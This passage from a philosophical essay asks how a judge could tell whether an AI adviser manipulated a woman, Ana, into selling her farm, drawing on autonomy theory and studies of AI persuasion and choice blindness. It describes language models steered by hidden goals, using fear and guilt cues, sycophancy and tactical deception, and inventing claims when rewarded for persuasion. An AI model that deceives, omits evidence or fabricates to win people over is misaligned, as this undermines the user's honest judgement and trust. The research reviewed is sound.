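- He has no compelling reason to expect that she would leave it out.

By Noggle's standard she has not manipulated him, since she is trying to keep his beliefs where she thinks they should be. Breakey replies that the man would want to decide on all the evidence he would find relevant, so he has not agreed to her leaving some of it out. She is also managing his thinking when she could have reasoned with him. Her silence works because people who argue a case usually present it as thorough and frank, and it would stop working if she admitted what she was doing. Breakey says it therefore fails a "sunlight test", which is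 close to the disclosure test.

The fifth condition keeps the account from condemning too much. Nobody expects a salesman or a politician to present the other side, and jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them. People who know they are listening to an advocate can look elsewhere for what was left out. Breakey also excuses people who leave something out for lack of time, but that excuse is weaker in long or repeated conversations.

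Suppose that over its thirty evenings with Ana, the adviser accurately described every bad harvest of the past decade but never mentioned a planned railway station that could make the land more valuable. Breakey would call this manipulation even if the adviser omitted the plan because it was convinced the station would never be built and that mentioning it would only confuse her. Its only defence would be that Ana should have known it was an advocate, which is hard to maintain when the company hid its commission and called the product an adviser.

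The same omission is innocent if the influencer only wanted to avoid a distraction and wasn't trying to win. So a judge would need to know the influencer's motive and also the omitted facts, which aren't in the transcript.

### Do manipulative techniques do the persuading?

A judge who can't establish motives or omissions might look for suspicious techniques instead. This helps only if those techniques change people's beliefs.

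In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read six cards that favoured one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the AI model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. The researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and not to invent information or deceive anyone in the rest. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

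The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, vilifying an out-group, making people doubt those around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. In the policy study, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Among people who had started out on the other side, about 49% switched sides when the model had those instructions, 46% when it had only the goal, and 31% when they read the cards. The two AI groups did not differ significantly on this or any other policy outcome.

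The instructions made more difference in the health and finance studies. In the health study, 55% of people who had preferred the other supplement switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions. Only 41% switched when the model had just the goal, and that was no better than the cards. One finance measure also showed a smaller but significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell how much more manipulative the instructions made the model in the other two studies.

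The results for single cues in the policy study were mixed. People tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it vilified an out-group or made them doubt those around them. These are correlations, so the model may, for example, have resorted to guilt with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

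The policy result also doesn't compare manipulation with open argument, because the model given only a goal still hid that goal and argued for one side. So the study suggests that guilt, fear and the other cues added little to one-sided persuasion with a hidden purpose. Breakey might object to that kind of persuasion even without those cues.

### Spotting the cues

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect the cues. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. It matched human raters' labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the detector had flagged. Experts then reviewed a few of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts' agreement with the detector was 0.15, and their agreement with lay raters was slightly below zero.

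Better training for raters might help, but the definitions are part of the difficulty. An appeal to fear counts as a cue if it exaggerates a real danger or makes one up, and blaming a group counts if the blame is unfair. Raters therefore need to know how great the danger is, or who was at fault, before they can label the reply. In a dispute about immigration or crime, the two sides may disagree on those very questions.

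Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, drew up a longer list of 15 strategies and used it to score 13 language models. Each model advised a simulated user, played by another language model, in 1,000 scenarios about topics such as shopping and life plans. Sycophantic feedback and tactical deception were among the most frequent strategies, while open gaslighting, the flat denial of facts, never occurred in the 13,000 conversations.

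The simulated user resisted less in more manipulative conversations, with a correlation of −0.89. This pattern is much more consistent than the DeepMind results with people, perhaps partly because Yue and colleagues correlated averages over many conversations, which hide the variation between them. A language model playing someone with assigned weaknesses may also give in more predictably than a person would. Their detector used each model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and a court examining Ana's adviser might not have access to the adviser's private reasoning.

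### Beating the debaters

If the cues add little, something else must explain why AI is so persuasive. To look for that explanation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. In the first two, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did.

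None of the human groups came close:

- 132 ordinary online workers managed 4.7 points.
- 87 people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants managed 7.2.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.
- 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm managed 6.9.

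The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they scored 9.7 points, which was not significantly better than before.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver and how fast.

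The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12. The handicap changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, so we can learn little from the experiments about how well it would have done by other means.

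The most worrying result is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

It is not clear why more claims persuade better. Each one might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and the transcript would be the same under all three. A process test has to distinguish them, because under the first two the listener is responding to reasons, while under the third she could be responding to more text than she had time to check.

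Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether long, fast messages leave people less room to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders, but they did not. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4.

### Taking out the ingredients

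Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated the same question by removing possible causes of persuasion one at a time. They worked with American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then talked to an AI that argued against it. These are the results of the first experiment:

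| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Open | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
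| Debate | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. Without evidence, the AI told stories, drew analogies and appealed to emotion, for instance by asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else.

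The open version comes close to running the disclosure test as an experiment, and the AI's persuasion largely passed. But participants learned only that the AI wanted to change their minds. The full test would also require telling them how the AI chose its arguments and whether it had left anything out.

The experiment could also reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points, so openness might have reduced the AI's effect by a quarter without showing up in the results. The version without facts removed specific evidence, sources and reasoning together, so "facts" here means all three.

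Halving the length did no visible harm, which seems to conflict with the previous study. One explanation is that the short version still made about 18 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed-down AI. Another is that participants had just told the AI why they believed their theory, so it could answer their reasons directly. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. In a policy discussion with a stranger, an influencer may have to make many points before finding one the listener cares about.

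### Honest persuasion or the wrong list?

One reading of these experiments is that AI mostly persuades people legitimately. Its effect on belief in conspiracy theories depended heavily on evidence and persisted when participants knew the AI's purpose. Stories and emotional appeals had much less effect. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts and logic, and even participants with little trust in AI changed their minds considerably. If this reading is right, a process test should classify most AI persuasion as legitimate, and a large effect should not be treated as a sign of manipulation.

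However, debunking is a favourable case, because the AI usually has the better evidence. AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, people are responding to what looks like evidence. This need not be irrational, since nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes and trusting a well-informed source is often sensible. But their reasoning then gives them little protection against a dishonest influencer.

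The other reading is that lists of forbidden techniques cover the wrong things. The prosecutor only had to choose the inquiry, and the woman in Breakey's example only had to keep quiet. In the DeepMind policy study, the model given only a goal steered people about as well as the one given manipulative instructions. If the steering lies in which facts people hear, how many they hear and who picked them, a judge who searches the transcript for appeals to guilt and fear will mostly miss it.

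The lists can still be useful, because an AI's techniques can change when developers train it to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey in London, and rewarded them for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Each trial came with a fixed set of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. With a juror who was hard to persuade, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were associated with larger changes of belief, but so was ordinary logical argument. As training went on, the models also became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, which is a problem for any test that depends on what the influencer believes.

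The jurors were language models, so the study shows little about people. But it suggests that today's AI systems may not stay restrained if developers reward them for changing minds. A list that includes fabrication would catch much of what Wei and colleagues observed, as long as the judge could check claims against the evidence file.

So a judge learns much more from finding lies or threats in a transcript than from finding none. To test the two readings, someone could show the persuaded participants the strongest true evidence that the AI left out. If their new beliefs survived, that would favour the first reading. If many of them changed their minds back, the selection of evidence had probably caused much of the original change. In Ana's case, a five-minute talk with a neighbour who has heard about the railway station might be enough to change her mind back.

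## Would the person endorse the change on reflection?

If five minutes with a neighbour would change Ana's mind back, her belief that she should sell looks more like the adviser's than her own. In an outcome test, the judge therefore asks whether Ana would endorse the change in her belief if she thought it over properly, rather than searching the transcript for tricks. This should appeal to anyone who fears that charges of manipulation become an excuse for overriding people's choices, since it relies on Ana's own judgement. But the adviser has been talking to her for a month and may have shaped that judgement too.

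### Approving of one's own attitudes

The test comes from work on autonomy, or self-government, most of which concerns desires. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. He compared two drug addicts who cannot resist their drug, an example Talbert (2009) discusses at length in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wishes it did not move him, so it acts on him like an outside force. The willing addict is glad of his craving, and Frankfurt thinks this makes it his own.

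Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped the explicit requirement that people identify with their desires, and required only that they be able to ask whether they do. One reason was that "identify" is ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging, as when a man admits that he has a bad temper, but a brainwashed man could admit to his new attitudes in the same way. If it means approving, a bad temper that the man regrets does not count as his own.

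John Christman's theory also covered only desires at first. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he conceded that this was too narrow and extended the theory to values, character traits and other states of mind.

The test of reflective endorsement is harder to apply to beliefs than to desires. You can want a cigarette and wish you didn't, but you can hardly believe that you should sell the farm while also thinking that this belief is mistaken. Anyone who sincerely holds a belief therefore approves of it in one sense, so people asked only whether they stand by their beliefs will always say yes. It is more useful to ask whether they approve of how they came to hold them.

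### Ann and Beth

Gorin's example of the dean who has a colleague brainwashed, mentioned earlier, comes from a thought experiment that Alfred Mele published in 1995. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann lives for her work, while Beth cares more about other things and has thought carefully about why. The dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, so he hires psychologists to work out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to secretly give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now loves her work, and when she reflects on her values, she approves of them just as Ann does.

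If approving of an attitude makes it one's own, Beth's new values are as much hers as Ann's are. Most people find this hard to accept. But as Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*, brainwashing need not leave an internal sign, such as an inability to question the new values. The brainwashers can leave Beth's ability to reflect intact and make the new values so central to her identity that she judges everything else by them.

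Frankfurt held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, then as far as his responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). Mele answers with harsher cases. In one, an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. It is hard to hold her responsible for what she does that morning.

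Talbert thinks we can blame people for acting on values that manipulators gave them. In a case he discusses, manipulators turn a woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, her act expresses real ill will towards the victim, and Talbert argues that this makes blame reasonable wherever the ill will came from.

Talbert may be right about blame, but that would not help the outcome test. Whether the victim can blame Beth is a separate question from whether Beth has a complaint against the people who changed her. She could be fully responsible for what she does with her new values and still have suffered a terrible wrong when she got them. The protection of minds concerns that wrong, and her present approval does not cancel it. Mele also mentions the worry that Beth may be a different person after so drastic a change.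 If she is, the person the brainwashers wronged no longer exists, and the judge is asking someone else to forgive them on her behalf.

### Learning how it happened

Christman's answer was to consider how a person's desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's first version, from 1991. It holds that a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

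By 2009 he had changed the question from whether she would have resisted the process to whether she could live with the result. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, gives the full set of conditions, which Christman wrote for a person's basic values and commitments:

- She is competent to form intentions based on the attitude and to act on them.
- She is able to reflect critically on the attitude and on whatever else basically motivates her.
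- She reflects on it at length and in a variety of conditions, in the light of an adequate account of how it arose. The reflection can be hypothetical.
- She would not then be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
- Nothing distorts this reflection.

Christman asks for an absence of alienation because he thinks wholehearted approval is too much to expect. Most people live with some inner conflict and can view it with a certain irony.

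Christman's test can give a different result from the disclosure test. Suppose Ana reads the transcript, learns about the commission and says she would never have listened if she had known. She then checks the land prices herself and decides selling is right anyway. The adviser's influence fails the disclosure test because it depended on her ignorance. Her belief still passes Christman's test because she does not reject it after learning how it arose.

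Quante doubts that alienation marks the right boundary. Christman sometimes seems to use the word for any firm rejection of a trait, and sometimes only for a rejection so deep that the person can no longer present a minimally settled sense of herself to others. If only the deep kind counts, the test would miss almost all everyday manipulation, since Ana can be furious with the adviser and still know who she is. If the milder kind counts, the test is about as demanding as the one Christman wanted to replace. Quante also points out that rejecting part of oneself after reflection is an exercise of autonomy, so it doesn't show that autonomy is missing.

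Beth is a problem for this version too. Suppose someone tells her about the dean. She now values philosophy above almost everything, so she may well be grateful to him. Weimer's objection is that her present mind dictates her response to the imagined reflection, and her present mind is what the brainwashers made. (How real people react when they find out that someone planted a belief in them is something that experimenters can study.)

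### Reflection that nothing has distorted

Christman can reply that Beth fails his last condition because the brainwashing distorts her reflection. But she weighs the evidence and draws conclusions as competently as Ann. We call her reflection distorted because we know that brainwashers supplied the values she reasons from, which is a judgment about the process that changed her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the difficulty as a regress. Manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. If her approval must be authentic, a further layer of approval can't settle whether it is, because that layer would need the same check. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by appealing first to a person's decisive commitments and later to her satisfaction with her motives,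 meaning that she feels no restlessness about them or resistance to them (*Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Beth is decisively committed and feels no restlessness, so she seems to meet both conditions.

Dworkin and Christman stop the regress by setting conditions on how the reflection takes place. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, calls this the procedural approach, in contrast to Frankfurt's structural one. The approach is circular, however, because Dworkin required reflection to be free from influences including hypnotic suggestion, subliminal influence and manipulation itself. A judge who used the outcome test to find out whether Ana's adviser manipulated her would therefore already need to be able to recognise manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the general point that it is very hard to separate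 reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy.

Quante finds a similar dilemma in hypothetical reflection. If the judge imagines Beth reflecting with the values she now has, she will give the brainwashers' answer. If the judge substitutes standards that seem plausible for people in general, the test no longer depends on Beth's own personality and history, which it was meant to respect.

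The circle may be less of a problem in practice than in theory, because a judge can arrange the reflection even though the adviser ran the thirty evenings. Ana can reflect in the morning, with the transcript in front of her, the adviser switched off and someone present who has no stake in the farm. Checking that setting for manipulation is much easier than reconstructing what happened during the month. But a good setting can't undo the month's effect on her beliefs. If the adviser taught her to distrust her brothers, she will still discount what they tell her.

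Quante proposes to presume that people are autonomous and to let anyone with a specific reason challenge the presumption. This stops the regress by deciding who has to prove what. It suits a court, and it protects Ana from having to justify every opinion she holds. But if someone influences a person without leaving traces, nobody will have a specific reason to challenge the presumption.

### Which Ana?

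So far the person reflecting has been the target after the change. The judge could ask the target's earlier self instead. This handles Beth's case, since she would have been horrified by the dean's plan. But people often come to value things they once despised, and giving the earlier self a veto would rule out those changes too. The test works better for beliefs if the judge asks about methods of persuasion. Before the month began, Ana couldn't endorse the conclusion that she should sell, because she didn't believe it, but she could have said that she was happy to be convinced by the accounts and not by reminders of her father's funeral.

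Sometimes the earlier self cannot know enough to answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that some real choices, such as having a first child, are similar, because the experience teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way and may also change what you care about. You can't judge the new life properly before you choose it, and by the time you can, you may be judging it with preferences it gave you. If the earlier self dreads the change and the later self is delighted with it, anyone applying the test needs a further reason to side with either.

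Some philosophers would turn to an idealised self who knows everything relevant. They developed the idea to explain what is rational to want or good for a person, but it can serve as a standard for endorsement. In what Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the available relevant information to mind at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed and fully rational version of you would want the actual you to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, which his dehydration would make hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

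A fully informed Ana would know about the commission and the railway station, but she would also know whether selling was wise. If the judge asks whether she shares the actual Ana's belief, the test only checks whether the belief is true. An honest adviser who gave sound reasons but turned out to be wrong would fail, and a manipulator who happened to be right would pass. The judge has to ask instead whether the informed Ana approves of how the adviser led the less informed Ana to her conclusion. To answer, she needs a view about which ways of influencing people are acceptable, so she needs a process test of her own.

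David Velleman objected to Brandt that information has no neutral form. The same facts can move a person differently depending on whether she gets them as words, pictures or statistics, and Brandt's requirement that they be vivid does not determine which form to use. Brandt's procedure therefore has the same framing problem that it was supposed to settle in the doctor's case.

Connie Rosati doubts that one person could hold all the perspectives this kind of reflection requires. To know what a life has to offer, you may have to see it as someone living it would. A devout nun and a restless adventurer, for example, each understand things the other can't because they have different temperaments. Even if someone could hold all these perspectives, acquiring them might change her so much that the original person would have little reason to treat her preferences as authoritative.

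Joe Carlsmith argues that idealisation can end in many different places. A person can reflect for a week or a thousand years, alone or in company, and can meet the arguments in different orders. There may be no fact about which route is right, and a person who chooses a route by her present values relies on the values she wanted to examine. He concludes that at some point people may simply have to decide what to stand for. Ana might decide to sell if she studies the harvest records first, but to keep her share if she begins with a long weekend at the farm, even though she ends up with the same information either way. If the judge required her to endorse the change on every reasonable route, few real changes of mind would pass, but if one route were enough, almost any change would. An adviser that could predict the routes could guide her onto the one it preferred, and *New circumstances, new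 values?* raises the possibility that a pleasant conversation with a mind far beyond ours could become the same thing as brainwashing.

### Three changes of mind

Consider three people whose verdicts on themselves differ.

An atheist starts going to church with a friend. He argues with the priest for a year, though he could stop at any time. He then converts and is glad he did.

A student's family has sold a herbal remedy for three generations. A lecturer takes her through the clinical trials, which show that the remedy does nothing. She accepts this and wishes she had never taken the course.

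A woman grew up in a commune whose leaders kept her away from outsiders and punished her for expressing doubts. She is now a contented adult, and when she learns how deliberately the leaders shaped her, she thanks them.

| Who judges | The convert | The student | The woman from the commune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self before the change | Rejects it | Would rather not know | Was too young to have a view |
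| Self after the change | Endorses it | Accepts the lesson, resents having learned it | Endorses it |
| Later self who knows how it happened | Endorses it | The same as before | Endorses it |
| Fully informed self, asked about the belief | Depends on whether God exists | Endorses it | Depends on whether the leaders' doctrine is true |

The student's case shows that being glad of a belief is a poor measure of endorsement. She thinks the lecturer's evidence is good, and that should be enough to count as endorsing a belief. If resentment counted as rejection, telling people unwelcome truths would violate their minds. Christman drew a related distinction between an attitude and its history, writing that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques that a crotchety old teacher used on him. Such a pupil could object to how he was taught without objecting to what he learned.

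The convert and the woman from the commune are harder to separate. Both are happy with their beliefs and remain happy when they know the full story. A defender of Christman could say that the woman fails his second condition because her upbringing destroyed her general capacity to reflect critically. That may be true of a crude commune, but a cleverer one could teach her to reason very well about everything, starting from its own doctrines, which would put her in Beth's position. The remaining difference is that the convert could argue and leave, and she could not.

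### Being able to steer and to stop

The researcher Nora Ammann has proposed a criterion for value changes based on this difference. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how far the person determined it herself, and on whether she could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm suggested one jazz video after another. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's a mixture of the two. Her criterion is a process test because it doesn't depend on whether the person is pleased with the result. Unlike the process tests based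 on trickery or bad reasons, it is about who controlled the change.

Critics have raised difficult cases against her view. Antidepressants can alter what a person values, and most people would accept this if the patient chose the treatment. But a patient may choose a drug without knowing that it will have a rare, terrible effect on him. Someone might also accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer, and then find the next pill a little easier to accept. He chooses to take each pill but eventually becomes someone he would never have chosen to be.

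Weimer uses a similar case from Mele. Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but finds that she can't get rid of the desire. She determined the change herself but lost the ability to correct it, so she meets only one half of Ammann's criterion. On Mele's own account, as Weimer reports it, a person is under compulsion if she acquired an attitude in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and as a result is practically unable to shed it. This covers Beth, but it would not cover Ana if a talk with her neighbour is enough to free her, even though the adviser may have manipulated her.

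Another critic argued that some changes are acceptable even if nobody can stop them midway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to halt. If both the present person and her idealised self would approve of the change, the critic saw no reason to insist on a way out. Ammann found this objection forceful but doubted that there is a single idealised self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. She accepted that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for every person it changed.

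People also absorb values from every new group they join, without planning to and usually without harm. Ammann accepts that everyone is influenced by their surroundings to some degree, and offers her criterion as a starting point that needs testing on cases such as parenting and education.

Self-determination needs some adjustment when applied to beliefs. The student who reads the trials can't choose what they show, and the reader of a good proof has even less choice about what to conclude. If self-determination meant control over the conclusion, the best evidence would violate it most. She should control the inquiry instead. She can question the lecturer, look for other trials and consult someone who disagrees. In the innocent version of Ana's month, she rang her brothers and talked to the neighbour. In the suspicious version, the adviser hinted that her brothers were dishonest until she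 stopped ringing them, which weakened her ability to correct its other influence. A judge can see that in a transcript and a phone record without deciding whether Ana should sell.

### Before and after the sale

If the month was the suspicious one and Ana goes on to sell, the result of the outcome test depends on when the judge applies it.

Before she signs, she is convinced and says so. If the judge shows her the transcript, she may be angry about the remarks on her father and want to start again, which would be good evidence of a breach. Or she may say the adviser only told her what she needed to hear. The judge then has to find out whether that is her considered opinion or another result of the thirty evenings.

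Just after the sale, she has a new reason to endorse it, because she can't take it back. She has told her friends, paid off a loan and slept well for the first time in weeks. Regret would now be painful and useless. Her approval is therefore weaker evidence than it was a week earlier, although nothing about the month has changed.

Ten years later, her answer depends largely on luck. If the railway station was built and the land is now worth four times as much, she may feel cheated, but she might feel the same if an honest friend had given her the advice. If she used the money to train as a nurse and met her husband at the hospital, she may be unable to wish the sale undone. Like Paul's vampire, she would be judging the change by attachments she has only because of it. She can be glad of her life and still think that the adviser treated her disgracefully, and only her judgment of the adviser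 bears on whether there was a breach.

The best time to ask is therefore before she signs, once she has slept, read the transcript, heard about the commission and the railway, and spent a weekend with her brothers. If she still wants to sell, her belief probably doesn't depend on the adviser's tactics, though the adviser may have wronged her by using them. If she refuses to see her brothers because she no longer trusts them, the judge will have to find out where the distrust came from.

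## Do people notice and reject beliefs that were planted in them?

The obvious way to find out where Ana's distrust of her brothers came from is to ask her. Process and outcome tests both depend on her answers, because the judge needs to know what persuaded her and whether she stands by the belief. Psychologists have spent half a century testing how well people can explain their own opinions. More recently, they have planted opinions in people to see whether those people would reject them.

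### Explaining one's own opinions

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question strange.

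People can also report influences that did not occur. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some got a version without a passage about a messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it made similar predictions about how it would have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people explain their own reactions as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause, and are right when that happens to be the real one. If so, Ana may be telling the judge that the accounts convinced her only because accounts seem like the kind of thing that would convince someone.

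A 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, comes closer to her situation. High school students gave their opinions on bussing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three who agreed with one another discussed the issue with a fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most of those who had favoured bussing turned against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned them that they would check. A control group remembered accurately. The students who had favoured bussing remembered, on average, having opposed it. Nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind, and students who hadn't noticed the change could hardly object to it.

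Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Critics soon added that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. More recent work has found better self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several differing features, such as homes to rent, and then report how they had decided. The researchers worked out the actual method from the choices. Accuracy varied a good deal but was often high, and participants did better than informed observers, which should not happen if people know their own minds only through theories an outsider would use.

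Both sets of findings could be right because they concern different things. Ana can probably say how much weight she gives to the price and how much to her childhood on the farm. She is less likely to know that the adviser brought up selling only when she was tired.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was among the most cited in its field, yet nobody had built a research programme on it. To remedy this, they studied what they call choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose.

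Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for their reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used sleight of hand to hand over the photograph they had not chosen. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count included those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked different than when they looked alike. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some praised features that only the substituted face had.

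Few people care much which of two strangers they called prettier. For Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, the same question arose about moral opinions, and they tested it with a trick clipboard:

1. A person walking through a park rated her agreement with twelve statements over two pages, on a scale from 1 to 9. One statement might be that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.
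2. When she folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper carrying some of the statements. Reversed versions lay underneath.
3. The experimenter asked her to turn back, read out some of her answers and explain them. Her rating was where she had left it, but the statement beside it now said "permitted", so she appeared to hold the opposite view.

Each of the 160 participants saw two reversed statements. They detected 47% of the reversals, counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards, and those who corrected an answer usually assumed they had misread the question. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed. Even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, nearly a third of reversals went undetected. People who described their moral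 opinions as strong were no better than others at detecting reversals.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the planted answers last. In two experiments, 140 and 232 participants answered questions about Swedish politics on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

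A week later, 41% of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment were still on the planted side, and 47% in the second. Only 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers had switched sides. This contrast exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they had been less sure of. Counting all the altered answers, corrected or not, is fairer because the tablet selected them at random. By that measure, altering an answer moved opinions by 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes. A week later, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

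Strandberg and colleagues also had half of the participants give reasons for the displayed answers, while the other half only confirmed them. Those who accepted an altered answer and gave reasons for it shifted about ten points further than those who accepted it without giving reasons. This is a problem for the outcome test, because a judge who asks Ana to explain why she should sell may strengthen the belief the judge is trying to examine.

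Researchers have found choice blindness in many other settings, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends it to investments and pensions, which are closer to Ana's problem. The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Strandberg and colleagues report that when Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested preferences for faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the preferences shifted at first but returned to normal within a week. People can also accept false beliefs about their past. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children, and a significant minority came to believe it after first denying it.

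### Failing to notice or failing to say

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil-size measurements and behavioural evidence to argue that many participants notice that their choice was swapped but don't report it. Others may accept the false outcome because they had only a faint idea of what they chose in the first place. On this view, "blindness" misdescribes much of what these experiments found.

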